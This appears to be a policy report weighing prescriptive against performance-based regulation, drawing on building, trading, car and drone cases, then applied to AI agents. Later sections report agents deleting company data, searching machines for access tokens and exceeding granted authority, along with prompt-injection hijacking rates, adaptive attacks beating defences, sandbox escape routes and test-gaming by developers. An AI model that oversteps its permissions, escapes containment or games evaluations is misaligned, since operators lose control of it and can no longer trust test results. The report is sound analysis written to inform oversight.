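Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's councils had their own detailed building rules. The Building Act of 1991 replaced those rules with a national code that described how a finished building should perform. Walls and roofs, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an officially approved design or persuade the council that a different one would meet the code. Private certifiers could also approve buildings, and they competed for builders' business.

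Builders then put up thousands of houses with plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang, and often no drained gap behind the outer wall. Changes to timber standards also allowed untreated pine in the frames. Water that got in through cracks could not dry out, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion. Many building companies had closed by then, so owners and councils paid much of the cost.

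Besides the code, the causes included a fashion for flat-walled Mediterranean styles, rapid building across the country, and a fall in the number of trained apprentices. The decision to allow untreated timber loosened a detailed standard, so it was not strictly a failure of outcome-based regulation. Vancouver, under a more prescriptive code, also had thousands of leaking apartments in the same period.

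Even so, New Zealand lacked several things the new system needed. "Undue dampness" has no numerical limit, and a wall that will rot in eight years looks fine at inspection. Many builders gained little from the freedom to choose their methods because they could not judge an unfamiliar cladding system, and they did not need a licence. Councils and certifiers often could not judge these systems either, and relied on manufacturers' claims and a few site visits.

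New Zealand kept the performance-based code but changed the system around it. A 2004 law provided for licensing builders and checking councils' competence, and ended private certification in its old form. The government also restored timber treatment and published more detailed designs, including a drained gap behind higher-risk walls.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete walls in combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

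English building regulations set a goal for such walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire" given the building's height, use and position. Official guidance described ways to comply, including fire ratings for materials and a large-scale test of a whole wall. The public inquiry found that the tower's walls did not meet the goal, although the council's building inspectors had approved the work. The architect, the contractors and the inspectors had each relied too much on others to check the cladding's fire safety.

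In its final report of September 2024, the inquiry also accused the manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty". Arconic, which made the panels, did not share with the product's certifier test results showing that the panels burned far worse when folded into the box shape used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and did not mention them in its marketing. Kingspan, whose insulation was on a small part of the tower, relied for years on a test of an older version of its product. Arconic has denied selling an unsafe product.

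The detailed guidance was also faulty, so the vague word "adequately" does not fully explain the disaster. One of the ratings in the guidance came from tests of a panel's surface, which were a poor guide to how the plastic inside would burn. In 2001 similar panels had failed badly in a test for the government, but officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The work went ahead despite a goal, a specific rating and an independent inspector.

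In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall in England, and of some others such as hospitals. An inspector can apply the ban by looking up a material's fire class, without judging how a whole wall would behave. One drawback is that the ban also restricts timber construction. By itself it did nothing for buildings that already had dangerous cladding, and it still depends on honest testing. Fires like Grenfell are too rare for the accident figures to show how many lives the ban has saved.

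Besides imposing the ban, England kept the functional requirement and created a Building Safety Regulator, which HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* describes as responsible for occupied high-risk buildings and for standards in the building control profession. The people responsible for a high-rise block of flats must now prepare a safety case report for it. Owners therefore have to look for other hazards themselves, in addition to complying with the ban on a material whose danger is now well understood.

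### When each type of requirement worked

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: how well people understood the hazard, how skilled the firms were, and whether officials could judge the result.

| Case | Was the hazard understood? | Could firms manage it? | Could officials judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers | Yes | Yes, with a device they could buy | Yes, by looking at the car |
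| Offshore safety cases | Partly, since each platform differs | Usually, with their own engineers | Mostly, with specialist inspectors |
| New Zealand homes | Not for the new wall designs | Often not | Often not |
| Grenfell Tower | Yes, but some who knew kept quiet | Not the firms on this project | No, and the test evidence misled them |

Once the law required couplers, nobody needed much skill to apply it. Offshore safety cases require far more skill, and they seem to have worked tolerably well because the operators are large companies and HSE has engineers who can question them. New Zealand gave similar freedom to small builders, and the inspectors often knew no more than the builders did.

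AI agents pose both kinds of hazard. A stray access token resembles the old coupler, while a series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together is more like the hazards of an oil platform. A leading AI developer may be able to write a good safety case about such a series, but most businesses that run agents are more like the New Zealand builders. This strengthens the case for giving those businesses a short list of required controls.

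Prescriptive rules can also fail when hazards interact. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, American offshore rules were mostly narrow technical requirements. Investigators criticised them for missing dangers that arise when equipment and people interact, and for encouraging companies to work through a checklist. The government then kept many of the technical rules and added a duty to run a safety management system.

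Four cases cannot show which type of regulation is best, and larger reviews have not settled the question. The National Academies committee on which Coglianese sat concluded in 2018 that claims about the merits of each type are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research comparing them is lacking. One reason is that disasters are rare, so a country can have a bad system for years without an accident to reveal it. The committee used its own studies of British, Norwegian and North American regulation to illustrate how the types work, but did not use them to rank the countries on safety.

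The committee did find that working systems usually mix the types, with narrow technical rules for known dangers and management duties for dangers that vary from site to site. It warned regulators not to rely on management duties that they cannot enforce or that firms lack the capacity to carry out. It also advised regulators to work with industry to collect data on near-misses, which happen often enough to study. For agents, near-misses would include deletions that a holding period stopped.

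## How earlier autonomous systems were regulated

Trading software, self-driving cars and drones all act without a person approving each step, so they are more like AI agents than couplers or oil platforms are. American regulators chose binding controls for trading software, voluntary safety reports for self-driving cars and fixed limits for drones, and have since had to add to all three.

### Controls on trading software

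A broker's computers can send orders to an exchange far faster than anyone can read them. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. The SEC was especially worried about customers whose orders reached the exchange without passing through the broker's own systems. Under the rule, a broker must block any order that would take it or its customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC explains that the broker's controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. The controls must be automatic and work before the trade, according to an alert on JD Supra, a legal news site.

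The European Union's technical standards on algorithmic trading are more detailed. They have bound investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018.

| Control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Price limits | Software blocks an order priced too far from the market |
| Size limits | Software blocks an order above a set value or number of shares |
| Message limit | Software caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends |
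| Repeat limit | After a strategy has run a set number of times, it stops until a designated employee restarts it |
| Kill function | The firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange |
| Real-time alerts | Staff get a warning within five seconds of a relevant event |

Firms must also test their systems with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so completed trades stand unless the exchange agrees to cancel them.

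Both sets of rules prescribe which safeguards a firm needs and where they go, but mostly leave the numerical limits to the firm. This lets a large bank and a small broker use very different limits, but it also lets a firm set a limit so high that it never blocks anything.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to two mistakes in the router, the software that sent customers' orders to the market. In 2005 Knight had moved some code and broken an old function that it no longer used but had left in place. In July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders triggered the broken function.

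Knight's router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so a customer's order for 1,000 shares, bought in lots of 100, would not stop after the tenth lot. The router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in another 74.

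The required controls would probably have stopped Knight's unwanted trades early, but the firm had not implemented them properly. It had no check comparing orders leaving the router with orders entering it. Its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so it could not halt trading automatically when the firm passed its capital limit (Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*). According to the SEC's order, the account collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit that no automated control enforced. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second.

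Staff also had a chance to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In its annual review of its controls, the firm had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

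Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. Its trading loss was almost 40 times larger and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival, Getco (Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*). The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger reason than any fine to connect its limits to its router, but it had not done so. This weakens the theory that firms will find such gaps out of self-interest, and also the theory that a mandate is enough, since the regulator found the gap only after the loss. A test order above the limit might have exposed the gap in minutes.

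One failure does not show that the rule was useless. Other brokers may have blocked similar errors, but they have little reason to publicise them.

### Later failures and AI traders

In August 2013 a faulty configuration at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. Staff had lifted blocks that could have stopped some of them. Goldman paid $7 million to settle charges under the same rule.

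A trading error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 suggests that automatic blocks work better than warnings a user can dismiss. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had also seen a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, but could dismiss it without scrolling through them. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it lacked a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

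FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, reports that some firms still set limits at unreasonable levels or cannot show why they chose them. Some also lack procedures to ensure that a limit raised for part of a day returns to its old value. Similarly, a company that gives its AI agent extra permissions for one task could easily fail to revoke them afterwards.

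FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that AI agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their actions can be hard to trace. It suggests monitoring what agents can access, recording what they do and deciding where a person should step in. FINRA applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses, so orders placed by an AI agent have to pass the same checks as any others.

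Those checks should work as well on an AI trader as on Knight's router, because they do not depend on why the software sent an order. They are less useful when many orders, each within the limits, together cause harm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A cap on order size would not catch that, so someone would have to look at the pattern of trades.

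### Self-driving cars before and after Tempe

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not cover how well software drives. In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, invited developers of self-driving cars to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" on 12 subjects, such as how the car detects objects and what it does when its software fails. Developers chose what evidence to include and did not need NHTSA's approval. The trade associations now want a very similar arrangement for AI agents.

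On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change erased her movement history, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

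Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for not supervising its drivers, and Arizona for weak oversight.

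The investigators also criticised NHTSA. Only 16 developers had published self-assessments, and NHTSA had no process for judging their quality. Uber published its first one eight months after the crash. The board recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate each one. A compulsory assessment would not necessarily have saved Herzberg, since Uber could have written a poor one, but a competent reviewer would probably have asked what replaced the emergency braking that Uber had disabled.

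NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, which NHTSA extended to five days in 2025. The order does not require any particular safeguard, but it lets the regulator learn about failures without relying on companies to volunteer the information.

Companies can still leave things out when the law requires them to report, but the requirement makes an outright lie easier to punish. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and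 a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have also used the reports to study safety. They compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the margin of error is wide because such crashes are rare. No regulator collects comparable data on coding agents.

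### The rules for cars in 2026

The American government is now developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to a July report in Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It still relies on persuasion for some problems. The transport department has urged developers to keep their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, and called a car that cannot deal with emergency crews a public danger (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

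NHTSA is also removing old requirements that are ill-suited to driverless cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles. Until such changes take effect, a company whose car lacks the required equipment needs a temporary exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained one in 2026. Bode, a Techdirt writer and harsh critic of Tesla, reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. The brake pedal requirement was sensible, but it depended on the unstated assumption that a car has a human driver.

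Britain set a general safety standard and required self-driving vehicles to be approved before use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person who is not driving cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government planned to introduce permits for small taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and start the full system in the second half of 2027.

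The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules started with detailed requirements. Its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, and the forum raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. The regulation normally requires a car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself. In January 2026 a working party approved much broader draft rules and sent them to the full forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case for the vehicle. Authorities or independent assessors check the evidence, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars on the road and report problems.

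The forum could set a speed and a number of seconds for lane keeping because the car had one job on one type of road. Nobody could list such numbers for every street, so the draft makes manufacturers analyse the risks themselves. The same reasoning applies to agents with many uses, but the draft's management duties are binding and subject to outside checks. Uber's experience with voluntary self-assessment is evidence against leaving out those checks.

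### Fixed limits and waivers for drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with simple limits for small commercial drones. The FAA's *Part 107* (2025), the current version of rules from 2016, covers drones under 55 pounds. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, and nobody may fly two at once. A drone may not carry hazardous material and must give way to all other aircraft. It must normally stay within 400 feet of the ground and below 100 miles an hour. The pilot has ten days to report a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property.

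These limits reduce the harm a drone can do without requiring the FAA to judge its software. They also rule out many useful flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* considers them appropriate for the low-risk flights of 2016, but notes that the area needing inspection after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles.

An operator that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight can apply for a waiver by showing the FAA how it will keep the flight safe. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) counts more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025. Applicants had to explain how their drones would detect and avoid other aircraft, and most used receivers that pick up the positions aircraft broadcast. Those receivers miss aircraft that do not broadcast, such as many gliders and crop dusters. The FAA has also approved cameras, microphones and radar.

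The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule for drones, but not for a company carrying other people's goods for pay (eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*). Delivery companies therefore need the kind of operating certificate that airlines hold. According to an FAA environmental decision, they will need one until the agency finishes its new rule and some preparatory work.

### The proposed rule for flights beyond sight

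In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most of these individual approvals with standard processes. An operator would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones.

| | Current fixed limits | Waiver | Proposed permit | Proposed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may fly** | Any licensed pilot who stays within the limits | An operator with individual approval | An operator with a limited fleet | An operator that passes a fuller review |
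| **Main conditions** | Drone in sight, one per pilot | Evidence that the flight is safe | For deliveries, up to 100 drones of 55 pounds each | Safety management system and training programme |

The figures for delivery permits come from Supply Chain Dive, which also reports that permit holders could fly over suburbs but not the most densely populated areas. Larger fleets and heavier drones, up to 1,320 pounds, would generally need a certificate.

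Much of the proposal is prescriptive. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists a ceiling of 400 feet and requirements for lights and a radio signal that identifies the drone. Operators would need approval for the area where they fly and could not fly over large open-air crowds. They would have to report security breaches that cause them to lose control of a drone. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* also lists a speed limit of 87 knots (100 miles an hour), the same as the current limit.

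The FAA's proposed drone rules would give manufacturers more freedom over design. A manufacturer would test its drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and then declare that it complied, instead of getting traditional certification for each aircraft type (DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025)). Industry would write much of the detail, but manufacturers could not choose standards freely.

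The Part 108 rule is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was legally due by 7 December. The FAA had published the proposal almost a year late, two months after a presidential order called for a final rule within 240 days, a deadline that fell in early 2026 according to the law firm Pillsbury.

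One difficulty is deciding which aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, aircraft with people on board that were not broadcasting their position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The FAA asked for more comments on this in January (FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). The FAA eventually wants drones and other aircraft to exchange positions, but GAO found that it had not said who would develop the technology or by when.

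### Whether aviation supports TechNet's argument

TechNet told NIST that aviation's move from "restrictive, one-size-fits-all waivers" to rules based on risk was a compelling precedent for guidance on agents. It did not name a rule, but the description fits drones flown beyond the operator's sight. The comparison has some merit because the FAA wants to match its requirements to the risk, and a company with three light drones would face less scrutiny than one with a large fleet over a city. TechNet wants guidance for agents to scale with risk in the same way.

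TechNet gets several details wrong, however. The FAA decides each waiver application separately, so waivers are not one-size-fits-all. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, calls the system "one-off approvals" in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA’s Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*. Only the fixed limits that operators wanted waived were uniform. TechNet also writes as if regulators had already made the change and seen it encourage innovation. Operators were still waiting for the final rule nine months after TechNet's filing, so nobody can yet know whether the change will be safe or useful.

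The new drone rule would be legally binding. Operators would need authorisation to fly drones beyond their line of sight, and certificate holders would have to run a safety management system. The drone industry supports the rule because it would replace slow, unpredictable approvals with published conditions. If AI agents were regulated the same way, which TechNet did not ask for, a company would need a permit before giving an agent access to a production database, and the regulator might cap the number of agents the company could run.

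The order of events also fits poorly with TechNet's position. The FAA first set strict limits, then used waivers for more than 1,000 operations to learn which flights were safe before proposing broader permission. A regulator could start by banning agents from taking irreversible actions without a delay, then grant exceptions to companies with good evidence of safety. This would be slow, and it would cost more for software than it did for drones, because millions of people could want an exception.

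### How AI agents differ

The three technologies differ in ways that help explain why regulators treated them differently.

| | Trading software | Self-driving cars | Drones | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of harm** | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | From one command to weeks of small errors |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Sometimes, if the exchange cancels trades | Not an injury or death | Not an injury or death | Sometimes, with backups or a delay |
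| **Ease of testing** | Good for order limits, poor for effects on the market | Good for single manoeuvres, poor for rare crashes | Good for height and weight, harder for avoiding aircraft | Good for permissions, poor for varied tasks |
| **Who holds the data?** | Brokers and exchanges | Developers, with compulsory crash reports | Operators, with some compulsory reports | Mostly the companies that run or host the agent |

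Autonomous systems can cause harm faster than people can intervene, which is a reason to prefer automatic limits to human supervision. The safety driver in Tempe had about five seconds to save Herzberg, but looked back at the road only about one second before the impact. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and could not find the fault in time. PocketOS's agent needed only one command to delete the company's data. Speed matters less when the action can be reversed. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks after Knight's failure.

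Limits are easier to write for trading software and drones than for AI agents because the same few measurements apply each time they act. Every order has a price and a size, and every drone has a weight and an altitude. An agent may send an email, buy a flight and delete a file, and a spending cap would cover only the flight. A regulator would need a separate limit for each kind of action, and someone would have to update the list when developers connected new tools.

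Brokers also have an obvious place for a control, just before the order reaches the exchange, and the law already requires them to register. Agents, by contrast, act through thousands of services run by companies that may not know an agent is involved. Cloud providers and payment networks are the closest equivalent to an exchange because many consequential actions pass through them. A rule for these companies would reach far more agents than one that relied on inspecting each business.

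The loss that Knight's router caused in 2012 closely resembles a risk that TechNet describes as "novel to agentic systems", which is harm by an agent acting within its permissions. Nobody had attacked the router, and Knight was entitled to the market access it used. The newer problem is that an agent can cause the same sort of harm by many unplanned routes. Knight's engineers could trace the loss to particular pieces of code and remove them, but PocketOS cannot stop Claude from looking for tokens by deleting a line of code.

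An agent's failures are also easier to hide than a self-driving car's. Bystanders and cameras often record a car crash, and regulators learned from video that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. When an agent corrupts a company's records, there may be no witness outside the company, and sometimes nobody inside notices either.

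## Whether an agent's safety can be measured well enough to regulate by results

The FAA can cap a drone's altitude at 400 feet because instruments can measure altitude. Regulating agents by results would likewise require someone to specify the result, measure it before release and monitor it afterwards. Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such rules work poorly when regulators cannot do this adequately.

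TechNet suggested four measures to NIST but attached no numbers to them. A drafter might turn them into targets like these.

| TechNet's measure | A possible legal target |
|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | Attackers hijack the agent in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Compliance with policy | The agent breaks no listed rule in 99.9% of its tasks |
| Time to detect odd behaviour | Staff learn of an unauthorised action within ten minutes |
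| Containment | No forbidden action takes effect outside the sandbox |

### How many trials a target needs

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and it never fails. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. One failure in the *n* runs would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

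| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Agents that don't meet a standard can pass smaller tests by chance. If a standard allows at most one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 test runs, an agent that averages three would still pass about one time in five.

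Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a filing by five researchers, says that no current agent comes close to the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability it would probably need to run critical infrastructure on its own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose a good deal but reliability improved only slightly. The newest of these models date from mid-2026, before GPT-6, so today's best agents may do better.

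High reliability matters more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). To complete 99.9% of such tasks without an error, it would need to get 99.999% of steps right. These figures assume that errors are independent. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better, and one whose mistakes lead to more mistakes would do worse.

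A large developer can afford the testing. If a trial costs $2, then 3,000 trials cost $6,000 and 300,000 cost $600,000. But the developer has to pay again whenever the model changes, because the old trials tested a different system. Three thousand clean runs of the March version don't show how rare a behaviour is if it first appears in June, such as searching a user's machine for tokens. The developer could argue that the two versions are similar enough for the old results to count for something, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement, not something the formula can determine. The Princeton researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable.

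The trials also have to vary, because running one refund request 3,000 times shows only how the agent handles that request. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. If an agent fails on the same few tasks every time, its owner can stop giving it those tasks, but if it fails on different tasks in each run, the owner can't tell which tasks are safe to give it.

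Other industries set safety targets that testing alone could never confirm. According to Rabanser and colleagues, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Regulators therefore also examine an aircraft's design and what happens when a part fails. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way, so safety assessments rely more on testing for agents than for aircraft.

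### Resistance to prompt injection

The formula describes ordinary use, in which future tasks resemble the test tasks, but an attacker looks for tasks that don't. An agent that fails on one input in 100,000 is 99.999% reliable for its normal users, but it could fail nearly every time for an attacker who has found that input.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the choice of attacks can change an agent's score. CAISI tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to write attacks aimed at that model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

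Published defences have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had been reported by their designers as almost perfect. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Models have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too high for the tests to tell them apart. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October 2026 safety tests, gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Even with a score that high, attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

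That estimate is rough because attempts on the same task are not independent. CAISI tried five kinds of hijacking, which succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt. After 25 attempts the average rose only to 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts, each with a 57% chance, would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some tasks evidently resisted most attempts. The average also combined sending a harmless email with stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them, so a regulator would have to decide how much each kind of hijacking matters.

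The number of attacks an agent has survived can also be a misleading measure of its safety. Developers often use automated tools to generate attacks and then train the agent on those that work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. A model trained on the larger set then fell for as many as 47.5% of new attacks, compared with 27.5% for a model trained on the smaller set. The test covered only 40 difficult tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons the researchers ran. They think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. If so, an agent that has survived 10,000 attacks may have faced only a few dozen distinct ones.

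Competitions give a better idea of what determined attackers can do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes another competition, in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 60,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3%. The researchers then built a benchmark from the competition data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The measured failure rate therefore depended heavily on which attacks the researchers counted.

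A legal target would have to specify the attacker as well as the agent. For example, it might require that five experts with 40 hours and full knowledge of the defences fail to hijack the agent. A regulator could run such a test, though the result would depend on which experts it hired.

### Compliance with policy

Many of the rules an agent has to follow are easy to state. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on a simulated airline help desk, where the rules included verifying a customer's identity and charging or refunding the correct amount. A second language model read the transcripts, marked violations and rated their severity. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

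The results are encouraging but too few to support a legal standard. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers kept the other 26 and ran each five times. Even with no failures in those 130 runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks.

The judge can also make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks a violation in one of every 200 correct runs. A flawless agent would then score 99.5% and could never demonstrate 99.9% compliance. A judge that overlooks violations would instead score agents that break rules too high. For some rules, ordinary software can replace the judge, for example by comparing a refund with the fare in the database. Checking a rule against misleading customers still requires a judge, and people would have to review a sample of its decisions.

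### Detection time and containment

A ten-minute limit on detecting incidents has to specify when the ten minutes begin. If an agent changes one price an hour for a week, each change may look reasonable, and a regulator would have to decide when staff should have noticed the pattern. Companies' own records also leave out the worst cases, because an incident that nobody notices has no detection time. A firm that detects five incidents in two minutes each and misses five others can report an average of two minutes.

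A tester could plant harmless incidents at random times and count how many the staff find within the time limit. Even if they found all 20, the rate of missed incidents could be as high as about 15%. The standard would also need a limit on false alarms. Otherwise a company could meet the target by sending alerts about almost everything, and its staff might ignore them as Knight's staff ignored their 97 emails. Monitoring is also still immature, as the Technology Policy Institute's survey noted, so two companies' detection times might not be comparable.

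Containment is the easiest of the four to test. Software outside the model applies the same rule every time, so the tester doesn't need 3,000 repeats and can spend the time trying different ways out of the sandbox.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting the control outside the model. An automated attacker that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets from systems with nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The 3/*n* formula would put its failure rate below 0.02%, but the formula doesn't strictly apply because the attacks were not a random sample. A better reason for confidence is that the attacker could manipulate the model but not the filter's code.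 Checking replies for a known secret is also much simpler than checking everything an agent might do with a dozen tools.

A containment test's main weakness is that it covers only the escape routes the tester thought of. A test that checked only the PocketOS agent's official permissions, and not other files on the machine, would have missed the token. An escape by an unknown route may also leave no record, although a blocked attempt usually leaves one.

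### Coglianese's four pitfalls

Firms may respond even to a good measure in ways the regulator did not intend. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes four problems that enthusiasts for these standards tend to overlook.

Flexible standards can lead to legal disputes, although supporters expect them to cause fewer. Businesses and environmental groups have repeatedly sued the EPA over its emissions limits. An AI developer whose agent failed a test would probably dispute the test, and would have a good argument if almost half of the tasks contained errors, as in the airline benchmark.

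Fraud is another problem, and Volkswagen is the best-known example. The EPA limited the nitrogen oxides that diesel cars could emit, but Volkswagen wrote software that recognised official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company evaded the limit for seven years, and the cheating began to emerge after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads.

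Companies can also "teach to the test" without breaking the law, by meeting a standard in the cheapest way even if that does little for the standard's purpose. A developer could train an agent to resist a public list of old attacks and leave it vulnerable to new ones. Regulators could keep the test attacks secret and replace them often, but developers would then find it harder to know what the law required.

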